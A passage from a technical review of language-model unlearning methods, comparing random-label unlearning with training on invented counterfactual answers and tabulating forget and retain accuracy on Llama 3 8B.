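Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used random labels for the text itself and no retained text. A language model with flat probabilities over its whole vocabulary produces gibberish, whereas a classifier with flat probabilities still outputs a class. After one removal request at a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell only from 78.9% to 77.7%, and retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.7%. After 100 successive requests at the same rate, forget accuracy was 0.4% and retain accuracy was 0.7%.

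This collapse looked total, but brief fine-tuning on the forgotten texts brought the accuracies back to 80.5% and 65.3%. Retain accuracy recovered even though the fine-tuning data included no retained text, so the model must have kept most of what it knew. After unlearning at ten times the learning rate, the same fine-tuning recovered only 4.3% and 2.8%. In the runs with 100 requests, random labels therefore either left the knowledge recoverable or badly damaged the model.

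Other methods train the model on plausible false answers. *CiPO* (2026) has a language model write them, with instructions to change every fact and give no hint of the original. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such training damages the knowledge a model should keep when the task is to forget real public figures. It divides the drop in retain accuracy by the drop in forget accuracy, so a ratio of 1 means the model lost as much of what it should keep as of what it should forget. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. NPO is a more stable relative of gradient ascent.

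| Method | New answer | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 92.3% | 92.1% | – |
| Gradient ascent | None specified | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 |
| NPO | None specified | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 |
| Refusal training | Refusal | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 |
| AltPO | Invented facts | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 |
| DPO-CF | Invented facts | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 |
| CFT | Invented facts | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 |

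The methods stopped at different levels of forgetting, which makes some of the damage they did hard to compare. But NPO and DPO-CF forgot almost equally, and retain accuracy was 32 points lower with DPO-CF, which trains on invented facts. The three methods that use invented facts also did the most damage to a second model, Mistral 7B.

Ye and colleagues trace part of the damage to contradictions among the invented training passages. One passage may put Stephen King's birthplace in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Nearly half the pairs of invented passages pulled the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than a tenth of the pairs of true ones. Contradictory labels average out in an image classifier, but in text each contradiction comes with a passage of fluent false statements that the model also learns. Keeping the invented facts consistent reduced the damage but took extra computation.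 *CiPO*'s instructions don't address this problem, since each prompt contains only one question and its answer.

Models trained on invented facts also made up more answers to questions unrelated to the people they were supposed to forget.
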